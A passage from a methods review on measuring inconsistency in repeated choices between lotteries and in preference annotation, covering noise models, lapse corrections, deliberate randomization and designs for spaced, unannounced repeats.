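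Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, applied a test of this kind to an experiment by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in which 18 people each saw 30 lottery pairs 20 times. The paper was a reply to the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, who had argued that the choices in this experiment were not independent with constant probabilities. About 3% of the 540 tests rejected independence, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so the researchers concluded that the assumption was safe. They also showed by simulation that Birnbaum's tests had unknown rates of false alarms.

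The 3% is less reassuring than it sounds, because the test is too lenient when one answer is much more common than the other. For a person who picks A 16 times out of 20, Cha and colleagues use a standard error of 2.0 switches, but if we shuffle that person's answers at random, the number of switches has a standard deviation of only 1.35. A fairer test would shuffle each person's answers a few thousand times and count how often the shuffled sequences contain as few switches as the real one.

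Each choice may also affect the next one, even when the next pair is different. Wilcox (2024) tested this in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*. Each of 204 people saw 12 target pairs twice, 50 trials apart. One showing of each target came right after a pair in which most people would take the riskier lottery, and the other came right after a pair in which most would take the safer one. If risky choices tend to follow risky choices, people should have taken more risk on the target after the first kind of pair. They took only very slightly more, and the difference was smaller than its standard error.

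This is encouraging for experiments that mix repeats with other questions, but it reveals little about memory. To interpret the results, Wilcox had to assume that people's choices were unaffected by what they had chosen 50 trials earlier. Researchers who study repeated comparisons most need to know whether that assumption holds. Wilcox also found almost no change in how often people took the riskier lottery, whereas people in several earlier experiments became more cautious over time. That check can detect a shift that most people share, but not opposite shifts that cancel out.

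### A schedule for repeats

For a single session, about 70 similar questions between showings is a reasonable minimum. Van Meurs and Saris's participants answered roughly that many in 24 minutes, after which memory stopped mattering. If people can come back for a second session, a gap of two days is probably enough. Schwarz and colleagues cite an experiment with health questionnaires in which consistency was about the same after two days as after two weeks. A longer gap leaves more time for preferences to change.

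A session might start with ten warm-up choices, followed by 40 test pairs, 40 fillers, and then the same 40 test pairs again. At 8.5 seconds per choice, the average for the repeated pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, this takes less than 20 minutes. To also measure drift, the researcher can run the same session again a few days later.

The fillers should resemble the repeated pairs, because similar questions seem to interfere with memory more than different ones do. A separate distraction task is probably not worth adding. Schwarz and colleagues had half of their participants spend a minute judging the grammar of sentences that contained fragments of the original question. Afterwards, 75% of this group said they remembered their answer, compared with 58% of the others.

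A few fillers can include an obviously better option, to catch people who aren't paying attention. Researchers should not exclude people for changing their answers on the repeated pairs, since doing so would remove the noise they are trying to measure.

The repeated pairs can stay in the same order, because Spicer and colleagues found no effect of order on consistency. In the session above, every pair would then return after exactly 79 other choices. If the researcher shuffled each set of 40, one pair might return after 40 choices and another after more than 100, and differences in memory could be mistaken for differences between the pairs.

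The computer should randomly choose which option appears on each side at every showing. This also protects the drift test, because the options will swap sides in about half of the comparisons within a session and about half of those between sessions. If they swapped sides only between sessions, side bias would look like drift.

Participants should know that some questions may look familiar and that they should answer each one by what they prefer at that moment. It is better not to tell them which questions will return or that the study is about consistency, because many people like to appear consistent. (Announcing the repeats and showing them back to back is useful for a different kind of study, one that tests whether people change their answers deliberately.) At the end, the researcher can explain the design, show each person a few of the repeated pairs, and ask whether they remember their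 first choice and what it was. The answers give an estimate of m for the people and pairs in that study, which is better than using an estimate from another study, such as a survey in Barcelona.

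## Whether errors depend on how close the options are

Converting a reversal rate to a scaled gap assumes that people make more errors as the options get closer in value. A single reversal rate cannot test that assumption. Suppose instead that a woman always knows which option she prefers, but on each showing she has a probability e of giving the opposite answer, perhaps because she misreads the question or clicks the wrong button. She reverses if she slips on exactly one of the two showings, so

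r = 2e(1 − e).

The constant-error model, which the economists Harless and Camerer applied to lottery choices in 1994, assumes that a person errs with the same probability, e, on every pair. The logit model assumes that errors become rarer as the difference in value between the options, x, grows. A reversal rate of 0.25 on one pair fits both models perfectly, with an e of 14.6% or an x of 1.76, but their predictions differ for other pairs. Under the constant-error model, someone would reverse as often when choosing between £5 and £500 as between two lotteries they like almost equally. Under the logit model, they would almost never turn down the £500.

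### Evidence against a constant error rate

Wakker, Erev and Weber also used a constant error rate in 1994, but their data fit it badly. Their reversal rates of 33% on close pairs and 16% on fillers imply error rates of 21% and 9%. Reversal rates also varied in Carbone and Hey's experiment, where 40% of people changed their answer on one pair, compared with an average of 12%. Under the constant-error model, everyone reverses at the same rate whichever lottery they prefer, so disagreement about which lottery was better cannot explain this difference.

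In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) compared three models of noise using an experiment in which participants answered each question twice. The constant-error model generally performed poorly. Stott lists several other papers that reject it and one exception, Carbone and Hey (2000), who found that it beat the probit model when they combined each with cumulative prospect theory.

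Stott suggests that their questions may have been too similar in difficulty to expose the problem with a constant error rate. A 40% chance of £40 and a 50% chance of £30 are hard to choose between, since they pay £16 and £15 on average. It is much easier to choose between a 5% chance of £40 and a 95% chance of £30. A constant error rate can fit well if an experiment contains only hard questions or only easy ones.

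Stott's own comparison of models also suggests that errors depend on how close the options are. For each of 96 participants, Stott ranked 256 versions of cumulative prospect theory from best (1) to worst (256). Versions with a constant error rate had an average rank of 169, compared with 117 for logit and 120 for probit. Versions that used the ratio of the two values instead of their difference did slightly better, at 107. Under the ratio rule, a person reverses as often between lotteries worth 10 and 20 to her as between lotteries worth 100 and 200. The ratio rule's advantage over logit nearly vanished when Stott dropped the weaker versions of the theory's other parts. Participants answered each question only once, so these ranks measure how well the models fit single choices, not reversals.

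Fitting a logit or probit model can make errors seem to depend on how close the options are even when they don't, because these models assume that they do. Researchers demonstrated this by simulating 93 people who each decided 170 bets by tossing a coin. They estimated each simulated person's attitude to risk from all of that person's choices, then plotted the same choices against the estimated utility gaps. The result was a smooth S-shaped curve, because the fitting procedure had found whatever attitude to risk made the coin tosses look most sensible. When they estimated attitudes from half of the choices and plotted the other half, the curve disappeared.

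The curve also appeared in real people's choices. In a card game, 93 students each decided 170 times whether to pay 10 cents to bet that a new card would beat the one on display. The researchers estimated attitudes to risk from the odd-numbered decisions and used them to calculate the gap in utility between the options in the even-numbered ones, and vice versa. Students went against their estimated preferences about half the time when the gap was close to zero, and almost never when it was very large. They also took longer to decide when the gap was small, which a fixed chance of clicking the wrong button would not explain. These "errors" are departures from an estimated preference, not different answers to the same question, so some may be mistakes in the estimate.

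### Where plain logit fails

Errors depend on how close the options are in utility, but also on other things. Suppose someone values money at face value, her β is 0.88 per pound, and she is offered either £10 for certain or a 90% chance of £10. The gamble is worth £1 less on average, so the logit model predicts she will take it 29% of the time and reverse her choice on 41% of repeats. People rarely choose such a gamble, because they can see that it can't pay more than £10 and might pay nothing. Loomes and Sugden likewise found that adding noise to the utility gap predicts more choices of dominated lotteries like this one than people actually make.

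However, people do not always notice when one option dominates another. In a version of the card game where one option was better whatever the player's attitude to risk, players still made more mistakes when the expected payouts were close.

Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, found a different problem when they tested models in which each lottery's value has its own random error, whose size does not depend on the other option. Plain logit is a strict version of these models, since it gives every lottery the same amount of noise.

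Each of 138 students chose between a 25% chance of £40 and various alternatives, facing each choice three times. The alternatives included four sure sums from £4 to £10 and four lotteries offering between a 10% and a 25% chance of £60. The students also chose between the same alternatives and a safer bet, which was a 90% chance of £10 for half the students and a 65% chance for the rest.

As the sure sum rose, students switched away from the safer bet abruptly and from the riskier bet gradually, as if the riskier bet's value were noisier. As the chance of £60 rose, they switched away from the riskier bet more abruptly than from the safer one, as if the safer bet's value were noisier. A fixed amount of noise in each bet's value cannot explain both patterns. With only three showings, the evidence on any one student is rough, but 101 of the 138 students showed a difference in this direction and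 only 19 the opposite.

One explanation is that preferences themselves vary from one occasion to the next. In a random-preference model, a person is in a slightly different mood at each showing, and she picks whatever is best according to that mood. Butler and colleagues simulated someone for whom £z has a utility of z to the power a, where a varies between 0.1 (very cautious) and 1.5 (fond of risk). From those figures we can calculate what she would consider exactly as good as each bet at the two extremes:

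| Bet | Equally good sure sum | Equally good chance of £60 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% chance of £10 | £0.13 to £7.50 | 4% to 54% |
| 25% chance of £40 | almost nothing to £15.87 | 14% to 24% |

Changes in her mood affect the value she puts on the riskier bet more when she compares the bets with sure sums, and the value she puts on the safer bet more when she compares them with chances of winning £60. The students' choices show the same pattern.

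£10 for certain is better than a 90% chance of £10 however cautious or bold she feels, so pure random preference predicts that she will never choose a dominated lottery. Loomes and Sugden observed a few such choices, which the model can't explain. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, got the best fit by combining random preference with a small chance of a "tremble", a choice unrelated to the options.

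Wilcox's rule of measuring each gap against the range of prizes, which he calls contextual utility, offers another explanation. It builds on experiments in which people confused tones more often when the whole set of tones covered a wider range. If R is the difference in utility between the best and worst prizes in the pair, and λ is a constant, the choice rule is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λΔu/R)).

In effect β is λ/R, so it falls as the range of prizes grows. Suppose λ is 10 and money is again worth its face value. Two lotteries whose values differ by £2 have a reversal rate of 0.21 if the prizes run from £0 to £10, and 0.47 if they run from £0 to £40. Plain logit would give the same rate for both ranges.

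Contextual utility explains half of what Butler and colleagues found. When the alternative is a sure sum, the prizes run up to £40 for the riskier bet but £10 for the safer one, so choices about the riskier bet should be noisier. When the alternative is a chance of £60, the prizes range from £0 to £60 for both bets, so the model can't account for noisier choices about the safer one.

A model by Blavatskyy explains both halves. It compares each of the two lotteries with the best lottery that both dominate. If one option dominates the other, the worse option is itself this benchmark, so its advantage over the benchmark is zero and the model predicts that nobody will choose it.

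Wilcox's contextual utility model predicts choices well for sets of prizes it was not fitted to. Wilcox fitted several models to the choices Hey and Orme's participants made between lotteries over £0, £10 and £20 and over £0, £10 and £30, then predicted the same people's choices over £10, £20 and £30. This was a hard test, because people took the safer lottery 76% of the time in the data used for fitting and only 38% of the time in the data he predicted. Contextual utility predicted significantly better than plain logit or random preference, although its advantage was not convincing on the data used for fitting. Changing the noise model also improved predictions more than replacing expected utility with a more flexible theory did.

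We can still convert r into the log-odds of a person's usual answer on a given pair. But if plain logit is wrong, those log-odds do not equal the utility gap multiplied by a single β for all pairs. A β measured on choices between bets and sure sums may therefore not apply to choices between two risky bets.

### Separating slips from stable preferences

Repeats can also show how many people hold an unusual preference and how many answered by mistake. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, describes a "true-and-error" model for this. The model assumes that each person has a true preference that stays fixed for a session, and that they give the opposite answer with probability e. Unlike in the constant-error model, e can differ from question to question, so the model doesn't predict whether errors depend on how close the options are. "True" means only that the preference is stable,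 and it could still come from misreading the question.

In Birnbaum's example, 100 people answer a question twice. Sixty-five choose A both times, 15 choose B both times, and 20 switch, ten in each direction. A reversal rate of 0.20 implies that e is 11.3%. On each showing 75% of people chose A, and working back through the slips gives the share who really prefer it:

(0.75 − 0.113)/(1 − 2 × 0.113) = 82%.

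If everyone really preferred A and slipped 25% of the time, we would expect only about six people to choose B twice, not 15. A quarter of the answers went to B, but about 18% of people really prefer it, and the other B answers were slips by people who prefer A.

This calculation assumes that people who prefer A make errors as often as people who prefer B. If they don't, asking twice only narrows the share who prefer A to between about 65% and 85%. A logit model in which people's utilities differ would fit the same numbers. The repeats do rule out everyone having the same 75% chance of choosing A.

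True preferences may also change between sessions. In Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, they drift over time, so answers far apart are less alike than answers close together. This gives another way to read the drift test, which compares reversal rates within and between sessions. A changed preference moves p from 1 − e to e, or back. The share of true preferences that have changed is therefore

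(between-session rate − within-session rate)/(1 − 2 × within-session rate).

If the rates are 0.26 and 0.20, the share is 0.06/0.60, or 10%. Under a logit model, the same two rates could instead come from small changes in p on most pairs.

### Plotting reversals against closeness

A researcher can check whether errors depend on how close the options are by grouping pairs by closeness and calculating each group's reversal rate. This table shows the expected reversal rates for equal numbers of four kinds of pair. The constant error rate in the second column gives the same overall reversal rate as plain logit.

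| Kind of pair | Constant error | Logit | Logit with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very close (x = 0.5) | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Fairly close (x = 1.5) | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Far apart (x = 3) | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Obvious | 0.21 | 0 | 0.095 |

Fifty repeated pairs in each group are enough to reject a constant error rate, because the difference between 0.47 and 0.09 is then nearly five standard errors.

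Closeness needs to be estimated from different answers than the ones used to calculate the reversal rates. If a researcher fits utilities to the answers from both showings, pairs with matching answers will tend to get large estimated gaps and pairs with reversals small ones. The plotted reversal rate will then fall as the estimated gap grows, even if everyone answered by tossing a coin. One remedy is to estimate utilities from half of the pairs and plot the reversal rates of the other half, as in the card experiment.

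Another way to measure how close two options are is to ask people how strongly they prefer their choice. Butler and colleagues' participants answered by sliding a cursor towards one option, with labels that ran from "slightly better" to "very much better". These ratings are best collected on a third showing, since a rating given alongside an answer may reflect the same passing impression as the answer. Decision times from a separate showing can substitute for ratings and are easier to collect. How evenly a group splits is a poor substitute, because people with firm but opposite preferences can also split evenly.

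Any measure of closeness will contain mistakes, and these flatten the curve relating closeness to reversals. If some pairs in the "far apart" group are actually close, the group's reversal rate will be too high, which could be mistaken for a constant chance of error. Pairs with an obvious answer help distinguish the two explanations, because the logit model predicts almost no reversals for them. Any that occur probably come from lapses.

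### Correcting for lapses

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained an early system on human comparisons of video clips. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within about five seconds. Because people make some errors however much better one clip is, the researchers added to the logit rule a 10% chance that the contractor answered at random. They assumed this figure rather than measuring it by repeating questions.

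The lapse rate, ε, is the share of answers that are random. If a person lapses on one or both showings, her two answers will differ half the time. The chance that she lapses on neither is (1 − ε)², which is 0.81 when ε is 10%. On obvious pairs, all reversals come from the other 19% of cases, so the reversal rate is 0.19/2, or 9.5%.

On harder pairs, reversals come from both lapses and ordinary noise. If r is the observed rate on those pairs and r₀ is the rate on obvious ones, the rate without lapses is

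(r − r₀)/(1 − 2r₀).

When r is 0.25 and r₀ is 0.095, the corrected rate is 0.155/0.81, or 0.19. The scaled gap is therefore 2.12, compared with 1.76 if we ignore lapses. The formula for the corrected rate also works for an average over pairs of unequal difficulty, as long as lapses are equally common on all of them.

The correction matters most when reversals are rare:

| Observed reversal rate | x with no lapses | x with 2% lapses | x with 5% lapses | x with 10% lapses |
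|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| 0.25 | 1.76 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 2.12 |
| 0.10 | 2.89 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 5.77 |

In the bottom row, a 10% lapse rate would account for nearly all of the reversals, so the estimate of 5.77 depends almost entirely on the exact value of ε. For pairs this easy, the data support a lower bound on x better than a point estimate.

Measuring the lapse rate, ε, is better than assuming it. If r₀ is the reversal rate on obvious pairs, then ε = 1 − √(1 − 2r₀). Ten obvious pairs are too few to measure one person's lapse rate, since someone who lapses 10% of the time has a 37% chance of showing no reversals on them. Pooling repeats across people gives a more precise estimate. With 100 repeats of obvious pairs and an r₀ of 0.095, changing r₀ by one standard error in either direction gives a corrected x in the example of between about 2.0 and 2.3.

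The obvious pairs should appear throughout the session, because lapses may become rarer with practice. Stott describes an analysis of Loomes and Sugden's data in which lapses, or "trembles", produced a reversal rate of 0.111 at the start of the experiment and 0.014 at the end. Using an early lapse rate to correct late answers would make people look far more consistent than they are.

Counting reversals on obvious pairs is also safer than counting wrong answers. In an earlier experiment of Birnbaum's, two of the 22 participants chose the dominated lottery all 60 times they saw such a pair, although their other choices were almost perfectly consistent. He suspects that they were looking for the "safe" option, the one whose prizes varied least, and did not compare the prizes. In his 2023 study of 220 people, nearly everyone who broke dominance also usually preferred safe gambles. If 4% of people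 always choose the dominated lottery and nobody lapses, counting wrong answers would give a lapse rate of 8%, while counting reversals would correctly give zero.

Researchers also define lapses differently. The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for algorithms that learn from preferences, follow the logit rule but sometimes give the opposite of the answer it produces. On an obvious pair, a flipped answer is always wrong, while a random answer is wrong half the time, so a 10% flip rate has the same effect as a 20% lapse rate. Either one produces reversals on 18% of obvious pairs, compared with 9.5% for a 10% lapse rate.

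## Whether people change their answers on purpose

The models so far treat a reversal as noise, meaning a slip or a passing change of mood. But a person may choose one lottery the first time and the other the second time on purpose, perhaps to hedge. Economists call this deliberate randomization. If it is common, a reversal rate partly measures what people want, and converting it into β makes them look noisier than they are.

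In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested whether 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles changed their answers on purpose. The students first saw ten pairs of lotteries three times each, with the repeats far apart and unannounced. Each pair also appeared once with a third option, which was to pay one token, worth 5 cents, to have the computer toss a coin between the two lotteries. Later they saw seven of the pairs three times in a row, and the instructions told them in advance that the pairs would repeat. The computer paid them for only one decision, drawn at random from the two parts.

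In the spaced part, 90% of the students varied their answer to at least one pair, compared with 71% in the announced part. Some students (29%) paid for a coin toss at least once. Almost all of the variation came from four pairs that Agranov and Ortoleva call "hard" because neither lottery is an obvious winner. In one of them, the first lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances, and the second paid between 32 and 56.

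Counting everyone who varied at least once makes people look erratic, because one change on any pair is enough to be counted. On an average hard pair, 46% of students varied in the spaced part and 41% in the announced part. With three showings, the reversal rate is two thirds of these figures, or 0.31 and 0.27. A rate of 0.31 is ordinary for close lottery pairs. The 0.27 in the announced part is harder to explain, because the students had given their previous answer only seconds earlier.

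Once the students knew about the repeats, they also seem to have divided into those who varied their answers and those who didn't. If all of them had been equally likely to vary on any given hard pair, about 88% would have varied on at least one in the announced part, but only 70% did. The same calculation for the spaced part gives 91%, almost exactly the actual figure.

### Varying as a hedge

Because only one randomly drawn decision counts, a student who picks lottery A twice and lottery B once gives herself a two-thirds chance of playing A and a one-third chance of playing B. Under expected utility theory, she gains nothing by mixing, because two thirds of A's utility plus one third of B's is never more than the utility of the better lottery.

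Agranov and Ortoleva use a different model, in which people are cautious. Suppose a person cannot decide between two ways of valuing money. By the first, lottery A is as good as £8 for certain and lottery B is as good as £4. By the second, these values are swapped. If she always uses the lower value, each lottery is worth £4 to her. A 50-50 chance of getting A or B is worth more than £4 by either valuation, so she prefers it to either lottery alone.

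Agranov and Ortoleva can conclude that students who varied their answers to the same question three times in a row were hedging only if they assume that noise stays the same from one showing to the next. If a student's mood affects her choices, it must not change during the three showings. If she weighs up the lotteries imperfectly, she must not weigh them up again when the same pair is repeated. Under this assumption, noise could explain reversals between distant showings but not between consecutive ones. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data cannot rule out new noise at every showing.

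The response times give the assumption some support. When a hard pair came up three times in a row, the median student took seven seconds to give the first answer and two seconds to give each of the others, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. Students seem to have already decided how they would answer the repeats.

Most of the students also said they had meant to vary. Two independent readers classified the explanations of 52 students who varied their answers to questions repeated in a row, and agreed on all 52. Of these students, 41 (79%) said they varied deliberately, six said they had changed their minds, and only one cited indifference. About 70% of those who said they varied deliberately mentioned hedging, diversifying or how risky the options were. But the students were asked for a reason, and people can invent one afterwards. Some reasons are also ambiguous. One student wrote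 that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try", which could equally describe someone close to indifference.

Agranov and Ortoleva got similar results in other settings when they told students that a question would be repeated three times. With prizes ten times larger, 13 of 26 students changed their answer. So did 34% of 47 students choosing between payments on different dates, and 42% of 57 students dividing money between themselves and two others.

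Agranov and Ortoleva think deliberate switching also largely explains reversals when repeats are spaced and unannounced, as in most experiments, because 61% of the students varied their answers in both parts and the same people tended to vary on the same questions. But that link is weak on the hard pairs. Students who varied on a hard pair in the announced part had also varied on it 54% of the time in the spaced part. The figure was still 40% for students who gave three matching answers in the announced part. These students apparently did not want to mix their answers, so noise more likely explains their earlier reversals.

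### The reply from strength of preference

In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary noise, which causes more reversals when options are close in value, explains most of this. The two lotteries in a "hard" pair differ by at most 7.25 tokens in average payout, while those in an "easy" pair differ by at least 15. Agranov and Ortoleva chose the hard pairs because people in a pilot study had split evenly on them and taken a long time to decide, which also tends to happen when options are close in value. They also reported that differences in utility explained little of the variation once they controlled for whether a pair was hard. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that hardness and closeness are nearly the same thing here, so an analysis that includes both measures cannot separate their effects.

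They then ran an experiment in Zurich with many pairs of intermediate difficulty, showing 103 students 37 pairs four times each. The repeats were spaced apart, and the students weren't warned about them. A student's four answers to a pair varied in 18.8% of cases. The figure was about 50% for the original hard pairs, 1.5% for the easy ones and 16% for 30 new pairs. The published splits imply an overall reversal rate of 0.10, lower than any in Stott's table, presumably because so many of the pairs were easy.

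In the second part, the students could choose a mixture openly. For each pair, they picked one of five urns, which held four balls each and gave lottery A a chance of 0, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They chose a mixture (25%, 50% or 75%) in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. If they had switched their earlier answers to create such a mixture, a student who picked the 75% urn should have chosen A on three of the four earlier showings. Only 15% of the 945 mixtures matched the student's earlier choices.

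An exact match was hard to achieve because the students did not know how many times each question would appear. Someone who aimed for 75% by picking A at random three quarters of the time would get exactly three As out of four only 42% of the time. For the mixtures that the students chose, random picking would have produced a match in about 40% of cases, still far more than the actual 15%. It would also have produced four identical answers in about 25% of cases, compared with the actual 61%. So most of the time, students who chose a mixture when offered one had not been creating it themselves.

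Students were still more likely to choose a mixture when their repeated answers had varied (51% of cases) than when they had not (19%). Alós-Ferrer and colleagues attribute this to the options being close, which makes people both less consistent and more willing to let chance decide. The same pattern would appear if students sometimes randomized on purpose.

Their other two experiments, both online, offered coin tosses. In one, 225 people took a free toss on 4.7% of choices, and on 5.5% when the experimenters halved every prize, which brought the options closer together. In the other, 221 people took a toss 11.9% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost between 10p and 50p.

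That 4.5% can't be compared directly with Agranov and Ortoleva's 29%, because it is a share of choices rather than of people. In the online experiment, 56 of the 221 people (25%) paid for at least one toss. This is fairly close to 29%, although the online participants had more opportunities to pay and faced higher fees.

At the end, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked this group about their answers. About 90% had noticed that some pairs were repeated, and most of those said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who had not tried, 10 mentioned hedging or something like it and 12 said they had changed their minds. The share who mentioned hedging, 10 out of 221, was much smaller than in the Los Angeles experiment, where the experimenters had announced the repeats in the instructions.

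Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomize, and they call the results from announced, consecutive repeats convincing evidence of this. They also accept that a few people vary their answers on purpose even when repeats aren't announced, and they admit that closeness does not explain why people are so consistent when one lottery dominates the other by a small amount. But they think deliberate randomization contributes little to reversals in ordinary experiments.

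The other side has also moved closer. In a later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) write that preferences do change and people do make mistakes, and they describe the desire to randomize as an additional cause. They also cite evidence from outside the laboratory, where German university applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time and 14% submitted inconsistent ones for no strategic reason.

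### Newer experiments on both sides

Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the comparison with 109 students in Rome and a different set of lotteries. When the repeats came in a row, switching fell from 34% to 20% on easy pairs and from 38% to 27% on hard ones. They attribute the drop to noise and most of the remaining switching to strategy. This interpretation requires the same assumption, that noise does not change between consecutive showings.

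They found that people switched most often when the attention-grabbing features of two lotteries favored different choices, for instance when one lottery offered a better chance of the top prize but also a bigger chance of winning nothing. They suggest that people usually choose the safer lottery in such pairs but occasionally try for the top prize.

Manghi and colleagues present this as an alternative to closeness, but the two ideas overlap. In their model, people vary their answers when a lottery's advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel out, which also makes two lotteries close in value. Their evidence against closeness is also mixed. The gap in average payout made no difference in one analysis, but in another, which allowed for conflicting features, people switched significantly more when the gap was small.

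In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli repeated the original experiment with 49 students in Los Angeles and recorded their mouse movements to find out what they were doing as they chose. In the spaced part, 84% of the students changed their answer at least once, compared with 65% in the announced part. A mouse path that bends towards the other option before reaching the chosen one is a sign of indecision. In the spaced part, the paths bent about as much on later showings as on the first. In the announced part, they bent a lot on the first showing and much less afterwards, which Adamo and Coricelli read as planning followed by execution.

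Adamo and Coricelli also argue that most students' variation was deliberate in the spaced part, because their paths were no more bent when they switched than when they repeated an answer. This argument seems weak, because someone who is nearly indifferent is equally torn whichever lottery she chooses, so noise would give the same result. In the announced part, the paths were more bent when students switched, which one would not expect from people carrying out a plan. On the hard pairs, varying answers in one part did not predict varying them in the other. Adamo and Coricelli also compared two simple models of the choices. The noisy model fitted slightly better than the deliberate one, though they consider the comparison inconclusive.

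Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, devised a more direct test of hedging and ran it online with 900 people. A participant first mixes two lotteries, A and B, in whatever proportion she likes, say 70% A and 30% B. She then mixes A with the mixture she has just made. If she chose 70/30 because it was the best mixture available, she should now put all the weight on it. If the 70% only reflects a noisy preference for A, she should lean towards A again.

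One group made their mixtures by choosing between the two lotteries ten times on one screen. In this group, 11.4% of the mixtures passed the test for hedging, fewer than the 18.2% that would have passed if people had answered at random. The noisy-preference account fitted 78.4% of the mixtures, but it would also have fitted 60% to 68% of random answers. Adeney therefore has better evidence against hedging than for any particular kind of noise.

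Some people may have failed the hedging test because they did not recognize their own mixtures. Two other groups set the proportions with a slider, and Adeney told one of them that their mixtures would appear again. In that group 23.7% passed, compared with 14.8% in the other. Even so, most people who mixed did not treat the mixture as their favourite option.

These experiments suggest that deliberate randomization plays a modest role. People commonly do it when an experimenter tells them that the same question will come up several times in a row. When the repeats are spaced and unannounced, noise on close pairs accounts for most of the reversals, though probably not all of them.

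### When the options are equally good

People can also reverse their answers because they are indifferent, with neither noise nor a plan involved. Suppose two lotteries are worth exactly the same to someone and the experimenter makes her pick one. Neither answer can be a mistake. If she takes whichever lottery she notices first, she may well reverse half the time. In the logit model, Δu is then 0, so the scaled gap is 0 whatever β is, and her reversals on this pair cannot be used to estimate β.

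Davidson and Marschak (1959) discussed treating every inconsistency as indifference, and warned that indifference would then seem to be everywhere. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) examined how much inconsistency indifference can explain. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 sets of two to four lotteries, each set five times. Participants could put off choosing at a small expected cost.

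About a quarter of the participants made all 75 decisions in line with one stable ranking that allowed ties, and roughly half of those people had at least one tie. Ties can therefore fully account for the reversals of about one participant in eight. For the other three quarters, no ranking fitted every decision, even with ties. Choices also became more orderly with practice. Nearly twice as many people made choices that fitted a ranking without ties in the last round as in the first, and stable ties would not produce that trend.

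If the students in the Zurich experiment had either been certain of their choice or flipped a fair coin on each pair, they should have produced about 1.33 three-to-one splits for every two-to-two split. They produced 512 and 204, a ratio of 2.5, which is about what normally distributed noise would give on pairs with widely varying gaps. So exact ties cannot be the main source of these reversals, unless indifferent people usually favour one of the options.

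### Designing the question

Deliberate randomization is another reason to space repeats and leave them unannounced when estimating β. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues worry that announced, consecutive repeats lead participants to think the experimenter expects them to vary their answers. That would raise the reversal rate, while memory of the first answer lowers it, so the observed rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on ordinary noise. A researcher who wants to know whether people like to vary their answers can add a short announced block at the end of the session, after the spaced repeats.

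We can also check how much deliberate randomization would matter. Suppose that on a share d of the pairs, she picks each option half the time on purpose. Those pairs have a reversal rate of 0.5, so the rate on the others is

(r − d/2)/(1 − d).

When r is 0.25 and d is 10%, this is 0.22. If the remaining pairs are equally hard, x rises from 1.76 to 1.92, or to 2.15 when d is 20%. These figures work best as a sensitivity check, because people seem to vary their answers deliberately mainly on close pairs, and leaving those pairs out would raise x even if the reversals on them were pure noise.

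If people can answer "no preference", they don't have to choose between options they like equally. Dohmen and Gerasimou cite three earlier studies in which people chose more consistently when they were free not to choose. But the remaining answers then cover only the pairs where people felt they had a preference, so the reversal rate will be lower than in a forced choice even if people's judgments are just as noisy.

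Suppose someone answers 200 pairs twice. She picks the same option both times on 140 pairs and reverses on 16. On 30 pairs she says "no preference" once, and on 14 she says it both times. If we ignore every pair with a "no preference" answer, the reversal rate is 16/156, or 0.10, and x is about 2.86. To estimate what a forced choice would have produced, we can treat each "no preference" as a coin toss. Half of the 44 pairs with such an answer then count as reversals, so the rate is (16 + 22)/200, or 0.19, and x is 2.13. Both figures are valid, but they treat "no preference" differently, so it would be a mistake to compare one study's 0.10 with another's 0.19.

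The size of this effect depends on how often people use the option, which varies with its wording and cost. In one experiment that Agranov and Ortoleva describe, people chose "I am not sure what to choose" less than 10% of the time, even though it gave them a random draw between the two options. In another, 53% of people took a free coin toss. Adeney's participants declined to specify a mixture in about 9% of cases with the slider and 13% with the ten repeated choices. A study that offers the option should word it the same way every time.

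Asking participants how strong their preference is when they see a pair for the third time avoids most of these problems. They still have to choose, so the reversal rate remains comparable with those in other forced-choice studies. Reversals on pairs with a strong reported preference should be examined more closely, since they may be slips or real changes of mind.

Researchers cannot use ratings to tell noise from deliberate randomization, because both are most common on close pairs, so they have to ask the participant. It is safer to ask first whether she noticed any repeats, then whether she tried to answer them consistently, and only then why her answers varied. Asking why invites her to supply a reason for something she may not have done on purpose.

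## Duplicate items in annotation work

An annotation project can measure reversals by putting some items into each annotator's queue twice. The software copies an item, swaps the sides if it is a pair of answers, and inserts the copy later without marking it as a repeat. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, chosen at random, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. Twenty is on the low side because people can remember answers for longer than that, but a longer gap is easy to arrange for someone who labels hundreds of items.

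In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings and raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. Each annotator answers 100 duplicates, enough to estimate a reversal rate of 0.25 to within about nine percentage points. They suggest that 15 to 20 duplicates per annotator are enough for a reliable estimate, but the margin of error would be about 20 points.

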